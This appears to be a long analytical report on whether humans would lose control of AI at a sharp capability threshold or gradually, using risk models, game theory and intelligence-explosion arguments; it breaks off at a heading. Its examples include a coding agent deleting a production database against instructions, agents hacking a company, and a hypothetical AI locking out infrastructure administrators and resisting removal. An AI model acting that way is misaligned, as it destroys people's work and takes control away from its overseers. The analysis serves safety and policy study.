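# Whether loss of control over AI would come at a sharp capability threshold or gradually, and what each picture means for rival states

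## What losing control of AI means, and why rival states have a stake in it

Loss of control over artificial intelligence means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down important AI systems without unacceptable losses. Lawmakers have begun to address this risk, according to the *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) from Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation. California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the incidents that leading AI developers should report, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk that they must assess. Loss of control also matters for international politics, because governments that fear it also fear that a rival will build the most powerful AI first, and acting on one fear tends to make the other worse.

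Among people who take the danger seriously, some think AI stays controllable up to a definite level of capability, beyond which humans may suddenly lose control. Others expect the risk to grow, or human control to weaken, gradually.

### Definitions and degrees

Two definitions matter most, because large groups of experts and officials worked out each one together. The EU's Code defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for policymakers, is stricter and requires that AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining ...". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same wording as the Report. Read literally, the Code's definition already covers a model that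 cheats on a test, since its user could not reliably direct it, while nothing now on the market comes close to meeting the stricter definition.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out which outcomes writers mean by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or expert definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They used these to define three degrees of loss of control.

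Deviation is a failure that does some harm but is easy to contain. For example, a coding system wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. In one scenario from the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People have to pull systems offline to remove the AI, and they slowly succeed even though it resists. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as anything can be, and the standard example is human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. Stix and colleagues adapted a threshold of about $1.4 billion in damage from an American government assessment of national risks. None of the scenarios fell below it, so the group does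 not count deviation as loss of control proper.

The scheme is useful but has two weaknesses. It is meant to measure severity and persistence separately, but Stix and colleagues use a single damage estimate for both, so it has no separate category for a disaster that does enormous harm in an hour and then stops. They also leave out human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain for their method. This is a serious omission for comparing sudden and slow losses of control, because a slow loss might well end in disempowerment rather than extinction.

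The words "at a cost they could bear" matter because people may be able to turn AI off but depend on it too much to do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares an economy that runs on AI to a power grid in this respect. People in that position have lost control for any practical purpose, even if no system ever deceived or attacked them. This is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls passive loss of control, which comes from over-reliance. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that evade or disable oversight.

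### Who has lost control of what

It matters who has lost control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) takes the developer's point of view and treats control as lost when the developer can no longer reliably predict or steer what its system does. That can happen while everyone else remains in control. For example, OpenAI temporarily lost control of its own agents when they hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, but governments continued to function.

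A government can lose control of its own functions without any such failure, even if every developer involved is satisfied with how its product works. Hendrycks and colleagues describe armed forces that adopt automated defence because an army without it would lose. After enough of these decisions, removing the AI would endanger the country, and officials have formal authority but little actual control.

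Humanity loses control of its future when no person or institution anywhere can regain that control. Either of the other failures could lead to this, but neither has to. One country's defeat is a different kind of loss. If a state conquers its neighbours with AI that obeys it, the neighbours lose their independence, but humans still control the AI.

Arguments about "control" often shift from one of these to another, and the experimental evidence makes that easy to do. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They rate loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence points towards it but the studies have serious flaws, above all artificial test conditions. The rating is not an estimate of probability. The studies cover models only up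 to mid-2025, so the review was already behind the technology when it was published. A test in which a model deceives its supervisors bears directly on a developer's control, but a conclusion about humanity's control requires a further argument about capability, access and how well people could respond.

### Alignment, automated research and decisive advantage

An AI system is aligned with a party if it robustly pursues the objectives that party intends. Training does not guarantee this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place and ignored the coin. Alignment with the developer is enough for the developer's control, as Uuk and colleagues note, but it is not strictly necessary, since outside safeguards might restrain a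 misaligned system. Whether they could restrain a very capable one is disputed. Alignment is also always with a particular party, so if a rival state solves the problem, its AI will do what that state wants.

AI research automation means handing the work of designing, training and testing AI to AI systems. It ranges from coding assistants to fully autonomous research, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. Automation could let better AI build still better AI, perhaps too quickly for safeguards or competitors to keep up. A lab that automates its research could therefore move towards a commanding lead and towards losing control of its AI at the same time.

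A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Such a lead would be hard to gain among nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a lesser dominance, in which a state can subdue its adversaries in most contests but their nuclear weapons still deter it, from a "strategic monopoly" that also overturns the nuclear balance. They suggest that AI might make such a monopoly possible by finding every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by producing a missile defence that works. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) had devised them. Others expect that rivals would soon gain the same advantage through spying. Nobody can settle this now, but a government could act on the fear that a rival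 will win such an advantage without being sure that it is possible.

### Why one state's AI is its rivals' problem

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) divide the dangers of a race into three kinds. A state may be overtaken, it may set off a war, or it and everyone else may lose control of what it builds. Arms races have always carried the first two risks. They consider the third new and argue that any analysis without it is drastically incomplete.

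A state that loses control of a sufficiently capable AI endangers its rivals too, because the AI would not stay within that state's borders. Rendall and colleagues point out that it could copy itself across the internet, hack into critical systems or persuade people to help it. Stix and colleagues likewise argue that events in one country could start a strict loss of control that would affect all countries alike. Rendall and colleagues conclude that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence. As a Cold War precedent for acting on such an interest, they note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

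That conclusion seems right for strict loss of control but much less secure for the bounded kind. If a failure shut down an enemy's ports for a month and went no further, some governments would privately welcome it. So rival states share the strongest interest in one another's safety where the danger is most extreme. Policymakers have the least experience with such dangers and, as Rendall and colleagues concede, are most likely to dismiss them as science fiction.

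A rival's success is frightening for an older reason, which is that the rival could overpower other states. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone possesses superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They argue that a reckless AI project therefore threatens other states whether its makers keep control of the AI or lose it, so they propose that states deter such projects by threatening to sabotage them, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The same fear could lead to war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would attack the other over research that looks harmless, since both have nuclear weapons, but they think the danger would be far greater if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

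Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that safety is instead a reason for the United States to race, because a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes China would neither strike first nor refuse American terms, and that a government which won the lead would care enough about alignment to use it that way. They also expect a race to use up the time and money that alignment research needs and to push the work into secrecy. Their reply is strong when the race is close, but weaker when one state is already far ahead and would have time for that research anyway.

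It is unclear whether there is a race at all. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a race almost entirely to people and companies associated with the United States. They add that China may start racing if it comes to believe the story.

### Two games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this situation. In both, states A and B each decide whether to race or hold back. Each state ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking listed first.

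In the prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to race while the other holds back:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Trust does not help, since a state certain that its rival would hold back would still race. Only something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, can lead both to hold back.

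In the coordination game (strictly, the version of it known as the stag hunt), each state would most like both to hold back:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does better to hold back if B does (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 1). Mutual restraint is stable once it exists, and so is mutual racing. Each state lacks assurance that the other will hold back. That assurance may be hard to get, because AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and Rendall and colleagues expect the two sides to reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

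The tables differ only in how a state ranks its two best outcomes, winning alone and restraint on both sides. A government that expects to keep control of its AI has reason to rank winning first, but if it thinks the winner would probably lose control, it has reason to prefer mutual restraint. In both tables, being left behind is the worst outcome. That ranking no longer holds if the risk of losing control is high enough, because a state that held back would suffer the same catastrophe as one that raced.

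The choice between the two models depends on how likely a state is to lose control of the AI it is about to build, and how much that likelihood changes with the next advance. If the risk is close to zero until some known level of capability, rivals can compete as hard as they like below that level and need to agree only on where to stop. If every advance adds a little risk, no level is safe, and every gain on a rival makes AI less safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives policymakers little help in telling which situation they face. It says it remains difficult to assess at what level of capability AI would be likely enough to undermine control to justify compulsory safeguards. Even if governments agreed on a level, capabilities may combine in ways that make it hard to tell when a system has passed it.

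## What "sharp" and "gradual" can mean

The words "sharp" and "gradual" cover four separate questions about loss of control: whether the risk jumps at some level of capability or climbs smoothly, whether the change takes weeks or decades, whether people can undo it, and whether they notice when it happens. Someone can answer "sharp" to one and "gradual" to another, so two people who agree that the danger is gradual may expect very different things.

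### Four kinds of sharpness

Imagine a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how capable the best AI systems are. No agreed scale of this kind exists, and the numbers below only illustrate the reasoning. In the purest version of the threshold picture, the risk of losing control is zero up to some level and certain from there on. In the simplest version of the gradual picture, it climbs in a straight line. Many plausible curves lie in between, such as the S-shaped logistic curve

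R(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − 50)/s)),

where R(c) is the risk at capability c and s sets how widely the rise spreads out. If s is 10, the risk goes from 10% at level 28 to 90% at level 72. If s is 1, it makes the same climb between levels 48 and 52, and it does no harm to call that a threshold.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a curve of this family to argue that several changes together, such as more autonomy, wider access and weaker safeguards, could make control deteriorate steeply without a true jump. The paper does not fit the curve to data, so it shows only that a steep decline is possible. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), a study of environmental disasters, models the danger as a jump and defends this as a reasonable approximation to a smooth but quick rise.

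Steepness also depends on the scale. The same history could look abrupt if capability is measured by test scores and gradual if it is measured by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A true jump would show up on any continuous scale, but a steep rise might look gradual on some scales. Anyone who claims that the risk rises sharply with capability therefore has to say how they measure capability.

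The speed of the change in calendar time is the slope of the curve multiplied by the rate at which capability grows. If capability grows by 5 points a year, the gentle curve (s = 10) takes almost nine years to go from 10% to 90%. If automated research raised the pace to 5 points a week, the same curve would take about nine weeks. The steep curve (s = 1) would take more than ten months at the slower pace. So someone who expects a smooth curve and very fast progress should expect a shorter crisis than someone who expects a threshold and slow progress.

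Whether nine weeks is abrupt depends on who has to respond. An engineer can revoke a system's access in an hour, while a legislature may need years. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the time between important changes in AI with the time people need to assess and respond to each one. They add that a slow response is not always dangerous, because existing restrictions may cover the new behaviour, or developers may be able to delay a release.

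A loss of control is sharp in its consequences if people cannot reverse it, which has little to do with how fast it happens. In the RAND scenario of an AI that locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, the loss is sudden, but people slowly undo it. A country that hands its administration to AI over thirty years may be unable to take it back because nobody remembers how to run it.

In some intermediate cases, people can reverse a change, but only by going back well past the point where it happened. Ecologists call this hysteresis. *Renewable Natural Resources with Tipping Points* (2025) describes a resource that reproduces poorly once its stock falls below one threshold and recovers only when the stock climbs above a second, higher one. Reliance on AI might work the same way. If a hospital lost the ability to manage without AI when it automated 80% of its work, a return to 79% would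 probably not restore that ability, because the experienced staff would have left. But as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

Visibility is the last kind of sharpness, and a change can be sharp in every other respect without being visible. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, reports the views of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell expects a transition after which people no longer have a say in what happens, though he does not think it will be sharp. He says an earlier transition is much harder to perceive. It comes when the time left before AI reaches the level at which people lose their say becomes shorter than the time they need to solve the control problem.

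This earlier transition is exactly defined, but nobody can observe it because nobody knows either length of time. Russell says that most of the people he talks to believe it has already happened, but their belief is better evidence of their mood than of the date. The transition could also be reversed, because slowing AI development would lengthen the time left.

### Five structures of risk

Economists who study fisheries, groundwater and the climate have worked out what a sensible manager should do when a system might suddenly collapse. Their models have one decision-maker and usually one measurable quantity, so they are much simpler than the AI case. They are still useful because using them requires choosing between assumptions that people tend to confuse when they talk about risk.

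In the simplest structure, AI stays under control below a capability level K and escapes control at K, and everyone knows K. Tsur and Zemel's *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events* considers a natural resource, such as the water in a lake, that supports both people and wildlife. If the manager knows how low the water can fall before the ecosystem collapses, the best plan keeps it above that level forever. Because the collapse never happens under this plan, its severity doesn't affect the plan, as long as the collapse is worth avoiding at all.

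With an unknown threshold, the critical level T is just as definite but nobody knows where it lies. A decision-maker can only hold beliefs about it, which a distribution F describes: F(c) is the probability that T is at or below c. The risk of having lost control by level c is therefore F(c). If AI has safely reached level a, the risk of going on to level b is

[F(b) − F(a)] / [1 − F(a)].

The division is there because safe arrival at a has ruled out every threshold below it.

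Suppose the threshold T is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. After a safe climb from 0 to 40, it must be somewhere in the remaining 60 points, so the step from 40 to 50 carries a risk of 10/60, or 16.7%, of crossing it. After a safe climb to 80, the step from 80 to 90 carries a risk of 10/20, or 50%. Each safe step therefore makes the next step of the same length more dangerous, even though a long record of safety naturally feels reassuring.

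Lemoine and Traeger's *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012) applies the same formula to global warming. In its main case, every temperature between the highest yet reached and 4.27°C of warming is equally likely to set off an irreversible change in the climate. Another half a degree of warming then has a 15% chance of setting off the change if it starts at 1°C, and a 39% chance if it starts at 3°C.

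These rising figures depend heavily on the assumption that a threshold exists somewhere in the range. Suppose there is a 50% chance of no threshold and a 50% chance of one that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The step from 40 to 50 then carries a risk of only 6.3%, and the step from 80 to 90 carries 8.3%. After a safe climb, any remaining threshold is still closer, but it is also more likely that there is none. Under other assumptions, a safe step does lower the risk of later ones. If the only possible threshold were at 10, for example, passing 10 safely would end the danger. People who disagree about how dangerous the next step is may therefore disagree mostly about whether a threshold exists.

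In the third structure, each new level carries a separate chance of failure. Perhaps each generation of AI needs a new design, and each design may or may not turn out controllable. No hidden line exists in advance, and the result depends on luck every time. If the chances of failure at the successive steps are q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ, the risk over the whole climb is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

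Five steps with a 10% risk each add up to 41%.

A continuing risk depends on time as well as on capability. Even if development stops, the systems already running could escape control next year, or the year after. They keep meeting new situations, and people keep finding new ways to misuse them or remove their safeguards. If the risk is p in each year, the total over n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 2% yearly risk comes to 18.3% over ten years and 64% over fifty. Tsur and Zemel's continuous version of the formula, 1 − e^(−ht), gives almost the same answer (18.1% over ten years for h = 2%). Their examples of this kind of danger are forest fires, disease outbreaks and other outside shocks. A resource that has survived at a certain level for years is still not safe there, because next year's conditions may be worse.

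A slow decline of control differs from all of these because it contains no single event whose probability one could calculate. Suppose people could at first take back every important task from AI without unbearable disruption, and the share they could take back then shrank by 5% a year. It would be 60% after ten years and 36% after twenty, and no year would stand out. Defining loss of control as the point where the share falls below 50% would be no more defensible than choosing 40%.

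Sienicki and Sienicki describe the underlying process as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

between what AI can do and people's capacity to understand, restrain and interrupt it. The gap widens whenever AI capability grows faster than that capacity, however smoothly both of them grow. They are careful about how little follows from this. The two quantities have no common unit, a widening gap may still leave a comfortable margin, and a gap that has stopped growing may already be unsafe.

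### Why an unknown threshold looks gradual

An unknown threshold and a separate chance at each level can produce exactly the same curve. Take the threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and climb in steps of ten. The risks of the first five steps, each conditional on having got that far, are 1/10, 1/9, 1/8, 1/7 and 1/6. The probability of surviving all five is

9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 1/2.

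Now suppose there is no threshold, and each step carries those same risks by chance. The probability of getting through safely is the same as before at every step, including one half at level 50. Any distribution F can be converted in this way into a list of step-by-step risks, and any such list can be converted back into a distribution.

A decision-maker who is sure that a sharp threshold exists, but unsure where it lies, faces a risk that rises gradually with capability. In the example, the total risk rises by one percentage point for every point of capability. A forecast in which the danger rises steadily with capability is therefore no evidence against a sharp threshold, since the forecaster may just not know where the threshold lies.

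In Lemoine and Traeger's climate model, the best carbon tax for 2015 is near $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide if there are no tipping points, and between $13.50 and $14 with the most severe tipping points they consider. The possibility of a tipping point affects policy much as an ordinary extra cost of emissions would, and there is no particular temperature at which the government in the model abruptly changes its policy.

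The two structures still differ in what people can learn. If there is a sharp threshold, research might locate it. If scientists could show that it lay between 60 and 70, people would know that every step up to 60 was safe and that the step from 60 to 70 would be fatal. If the risk is gradual, there is no threshold to find, although research might lower the chance of failure at each step.

The two pictures also differ in the risk to a second project after a first has safely reached level 50. If both face the same threshold, the second can reach that level without risk. If every level is a matter of luck, and the two projects' luck is independent, the second still runs a 50% risk. Before either project starts, the chance that at least one will fail is then 75%. In practice two laboratories would not share a threshold exactly, since their designs and safeguards differ, so the second project's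 risk is probably between these two cases.

The curves also match only as the level first rises. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, warn against treating an unknown threshold as a danger that depends only on the present level. If a system has already reached level 50 and falls back to 40, returning to 50 tests no new levels.

### What stopping achieves

Suppose AI has reached level 50 under control and everyone then stops advancing it. A state that stops alone still faces the risk from rivals that continue.

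| Structure | Halting at level 50 | Going back to level 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Known threshold above 50 | No risk | No benefit |
| Unknown threshold | No further risk | No benefit |
| Separate chance at each new level | No further risk | No benefit |
| Continuing risk of 2% a year | 18.3% over ten years | Lower risk, if the yearly risk is lower at 40 |
| Slow decline of control | Decline may continue as people rely more on existing systems | Helps only if people can still manage without the newer systems |

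If the threshold is unknown, halting at level 50 adds no risk, because that level has already proved safe. If the risk recurs every year, halting only keeps the yearly risk from rising. If that risk were 2% at level 50 and 0.5% at level 40, retreating to 40 would cut the ten-year total from 18.3% to 4.9%. If it were the same at both levels, retreating would not reduce it. Tsur and Zemel find an equivalent result in their model of resource management. When the yearly danger and the damage do not depend on how much of the resource remains, the manager has no reason to conserve more of it, even if the possible loss is enormous.

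Tsur and Zemel also show that the best place to stop can depend on where one starts. When the threshold is unknown, staying put is the best plan across a range of levels. A society at level 40 might rightly refuse to climb to 60, while an otherwise identical society that had already reached 60 safely would be right to stay there, because retreating would give up benefits without reducing its risk. Under a continuing risk, however, their model has a single best level, and a society above it should come down however long it has been safe.

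All this assumes that people can stop exactly where they choose. But temperatures keep rising for a time after the concentration of carbon dioxide stops rising. When Lemoine and Traeger leave this delay out of their model, the best policy holds the temperature at the highest level known to be safe for most of a century. That long plateau disappears when they include the delay, because holding the temperature steady would take large and costly policy changes from one period to the next. AI could have a similar delay. If a government banned the training of new models, developers might still find better ways to use existing ones, raising capability past the level at which the government meant to stop.

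When disaster comes some time after the threshold is crossed, reaching a level without disaster no longer proves that the level is safe. Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on thin ice, which cracks before it breaks, so the skater can still turn back. But in their model, nobody sees the crack. Their term "legacy of the past" means the probability that earlier steps have already set off a catastrophe that has not yet arrived. An AI example might be a system that has already copied itself beyond its developer's reach but has not yet done anything people would notice.

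Suppose AI capability rises quickly from 0 to 50, with a 50% chance that it has crossed the threshold, and that crossing it leads to disaster after five years on average. When people stop, the legacy, meaning the chance that past steps will still cause disaster, is 50%. If no disaster occurs, it falls to 27% after five years and 12% after ten. Stopping is still worthwhile because it adds no new risk and gives people time to learn whether the earlier steps were safe. A rapid recent climb leaves a larger legacy than the same climb made long ago.

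Guillouet and Martimort combine a hidden threshold with a continuing risk. The only effect of crossing the threshold is to start a yearly chance of catastrophe, and nobody can tell that it has started until a catastrophe happens. The change is therefore sharp in capability but spread out in time. If the yearly chance were 2%, a government that stopped at 50, with a 50% chance of having crossed, would face a risk of about 9% over the next ten years. It would learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe, since they would lower the probability of having crossed only from 50% to 45%.

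The best response to a catastrophe that may already be on its way depends on whether people can soften it. Liski and Salanié use a pandemic as an example. If fewer infections would limit the harm when hospitals are overwhelmed, the best policy may be a strict early lockdown, followed by a gradual return to the old level of infections or even a higher one as the danger fades. If little can reduce the harm, the best policy becomes less cautious as the chance that the catastrophe has already been triggered rises, because people may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. Guillouet and Martimort's decision-maker becomes similarly fatalistic when almost certain that the threshold has been crossed. Their model assumes that nothing anyone does after the crossing can lower the danger. That assumption may fit a melting ice sheet, but it fits AI only if people have already lost the ability to shut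 the systems down or manage without them.

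## The argument that fully automated AI research is the threshold

Many people who expect a sharp threshold place it at the point where AI can do all the work of AI research without human help. Their argument has four premises. AI will become able to do all of that work. Each generation of AI will then build a better one, so progress will be self-reinforcing. Safeguards will not keep pace. And once people lose control of the resulting AI, they will be unable to regain it.

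Evidence of rapid growth supports only half of the argument, because someone could accept that AI progress will feed on itself and still deny that people would lose control. The threshold picture also requires the risk to be low until research is fully automated.

### From Good to the intelligence recursion

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines with human abilities would soon outstrip people. The mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason in 1965. An "ultraintelligent" machine would far surpass every human at all intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

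*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that fully automated AI research need not lead to an intelligence explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research runs short of something that AI cannot supply. For example, a machine might design a slightly better successor, which designs one that improves on it by even less, until progress fades.

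Hendrycks and colleagues describe an intelligence recursion in which a population of AIs, rather than Good's single machine, jointly designs the next generation. Suppose one AI does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its developer runs 10,000 copies. The copies would do as much work as a million researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume that progress would be a million times faster, but they note that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

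A workforce of that size is plausible on existing hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimate on OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. AI systems use roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so that capacity is equivalent to 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among the paper's co-authors.

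### When growth speeds up

Economists have a simple model of how research effort turns into progress, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software, for instance how much work it can do on a given set of chips, and let E be the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ.

The exponent λ measures the benefit of extra researchers. If λ is 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

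Once AI does all the research, E grows with A, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the equation gives a growth rate of

(1/A) dA/dt = c A^(λ−β),

where c is a constant. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, so growth speeds up when r is above 1. (Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

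Suppose the first doubling of A takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take.

| λ | β | r | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 5.6 months | 58 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 6 months | 60 months |
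| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 6.4 months | 62 months |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 20.9 months | 121 months |

The threshold in this model, r = 1, separates growth that will eventually speed up from growth that will eventually slow down. Nothing visibly jumps as r passes 1, and the two kinds of growth can look the same for a long time. After five years, the futures produced by an r of 1.02 and an r of 0.98 differ by four months.

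Taken literally, the top row reaches infinite quality after about 90 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and he shows that it is harder to achieve than the equation suggests. The equation treats feedback as instantaneous, but a new AI has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can improve the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any period, and growth cannot become infinite however large each improvement is.

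He thinks growth will more likely speed up while AI removes slow human steps from the research process, then settle at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. This does not reassure him, because if automation made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, society would still face a decade's worth of change every year.

### The chain-reaction analogy

People often compare an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. Below 1 the reaction dies out, at 1 it is steady, and above 1 it grows. Burtsev (2026) derives a similar number for AI in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. It compares how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research with how much harder that research has become. Above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next.

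The comparison is most useful for showing how delay affects control. In a typical reactor, most neutrons cause another fission within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If all of them did, a multiplication factor of 1.001 would increase the power more than 20,000-fold in one second, and nobody could control it. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge seconds or minutes later. At a factor of 1.001, the reaction needs these delayed neutrons to keep growing, so its power rises by only about 1% a second and operators have time to respond. They lose that time if the factor exceeds about 1.0065, because the reaction can then grow without the delayed neutrons.

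Human review and long training runs may slow AI research in a similar way. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. In Burtsev's model, if the multiplication number is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, a small gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however many researchers or chips a developer adds. With a one-month cycle, it could grow about 130-fold. Shortening the cycle may therefore do more to make growth unmanageable than merely pushing the number past 1.

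The analogy also shows that a process can pass the threshold of self-amplification and stay under control. Reactor operators take the multiplication factor slightly above 1 whenever they raise the power, without losing control. A self-amplifying process is uncontrolled only if it moves too fast for the people managing it, or if they have no way to stop it.

The analogy is misleading in other ways. Physicists can calculate a reactor's multiplication factor in advance, but nobody can do this for AI research. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range cannot prove whether growth will explode unless one already knows the form of the equation. Physics guarantees the delayed neutrons in a reactor, while AI developers have strong commercial reasons to remove delays. AI systems could also get better at research and interfere with the controls placed on them, which neutrons cannot do in a reactor.

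### Whether the loop is strong enough

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has done much of the work on explosions driven by software alone, and its researcher Tom Davidson is one of Chan's co-authors. Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation.

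These estimates are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values below 1. The number of published authors is a crude measure of research effort. The data also come from years when computing power grew very quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make r too high. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low.

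Another weakness of the 17-month figure is that it uses an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the researchers would more than double progress. The usual assumption is that researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. So even a good estimate of r would not be enough to work out how long people would have to respond.

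Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI progress would already speed up by itself if developers stopped adding staff and chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. On their rough assumptions, progress would speed up by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI that scored 16 points higher than the models of early 2025, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too generous. They conclude that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is probably too weak at present but is getting stronger.

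That conclusion could change with a single input. Their calculation assumes that improved algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, but they also list an estimate of a tenth. With that figure, and everything else unchanged, the loop would need about 7% per point, which is less than the 9% implied by the engineers' reports. But if the true gain in productivity was twofold, the implied figure falls to about 4% per point, and the loop is too weak with either estimate of algorithmic progress. Twofold is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Better data from the companies could settle much of this disagreement, but outsiders do not have it.

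The most serious physical obstacle is computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas, and by one estimate experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with the rest going to final training runs. Millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Chan and colleagues accept that a software-driven explosion is probably impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The obstacle is much weaker if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, but existing studies have not determined whether they can.

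Growth could also be confined to a few abilities. AI learns fastest where it can check its own answers, as in mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration in which AI becomes extremely good at making algorithms efficient but improves much less elsewhere. The acceleration might also be short. If two steps in building a model cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves, and further gains must come from the other step. A narrow acceleration would be less dangerous than a general one but still not safe, because AI can also quickly test whether a hacking attempt has worked.

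The philosopher David Thorstad has written what Rendall and colleagues regard as perhaps one of the two strongest papers against the idea of an intelligence explosion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) places him among critics who think that arguments for an explosion rest on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth, or about what more intelligence would achieve in practice. The objection about growth damages Good's argument, because he simply asserted that an explosion would follow. It has less force against recent models, which state the condition for acceleration and leave open whether it holds. The objection about intelligence is harder to answer. Ord observes that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that a very large number of ordinary researchers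 may never match one brilliant one.

### Where developers draw the line

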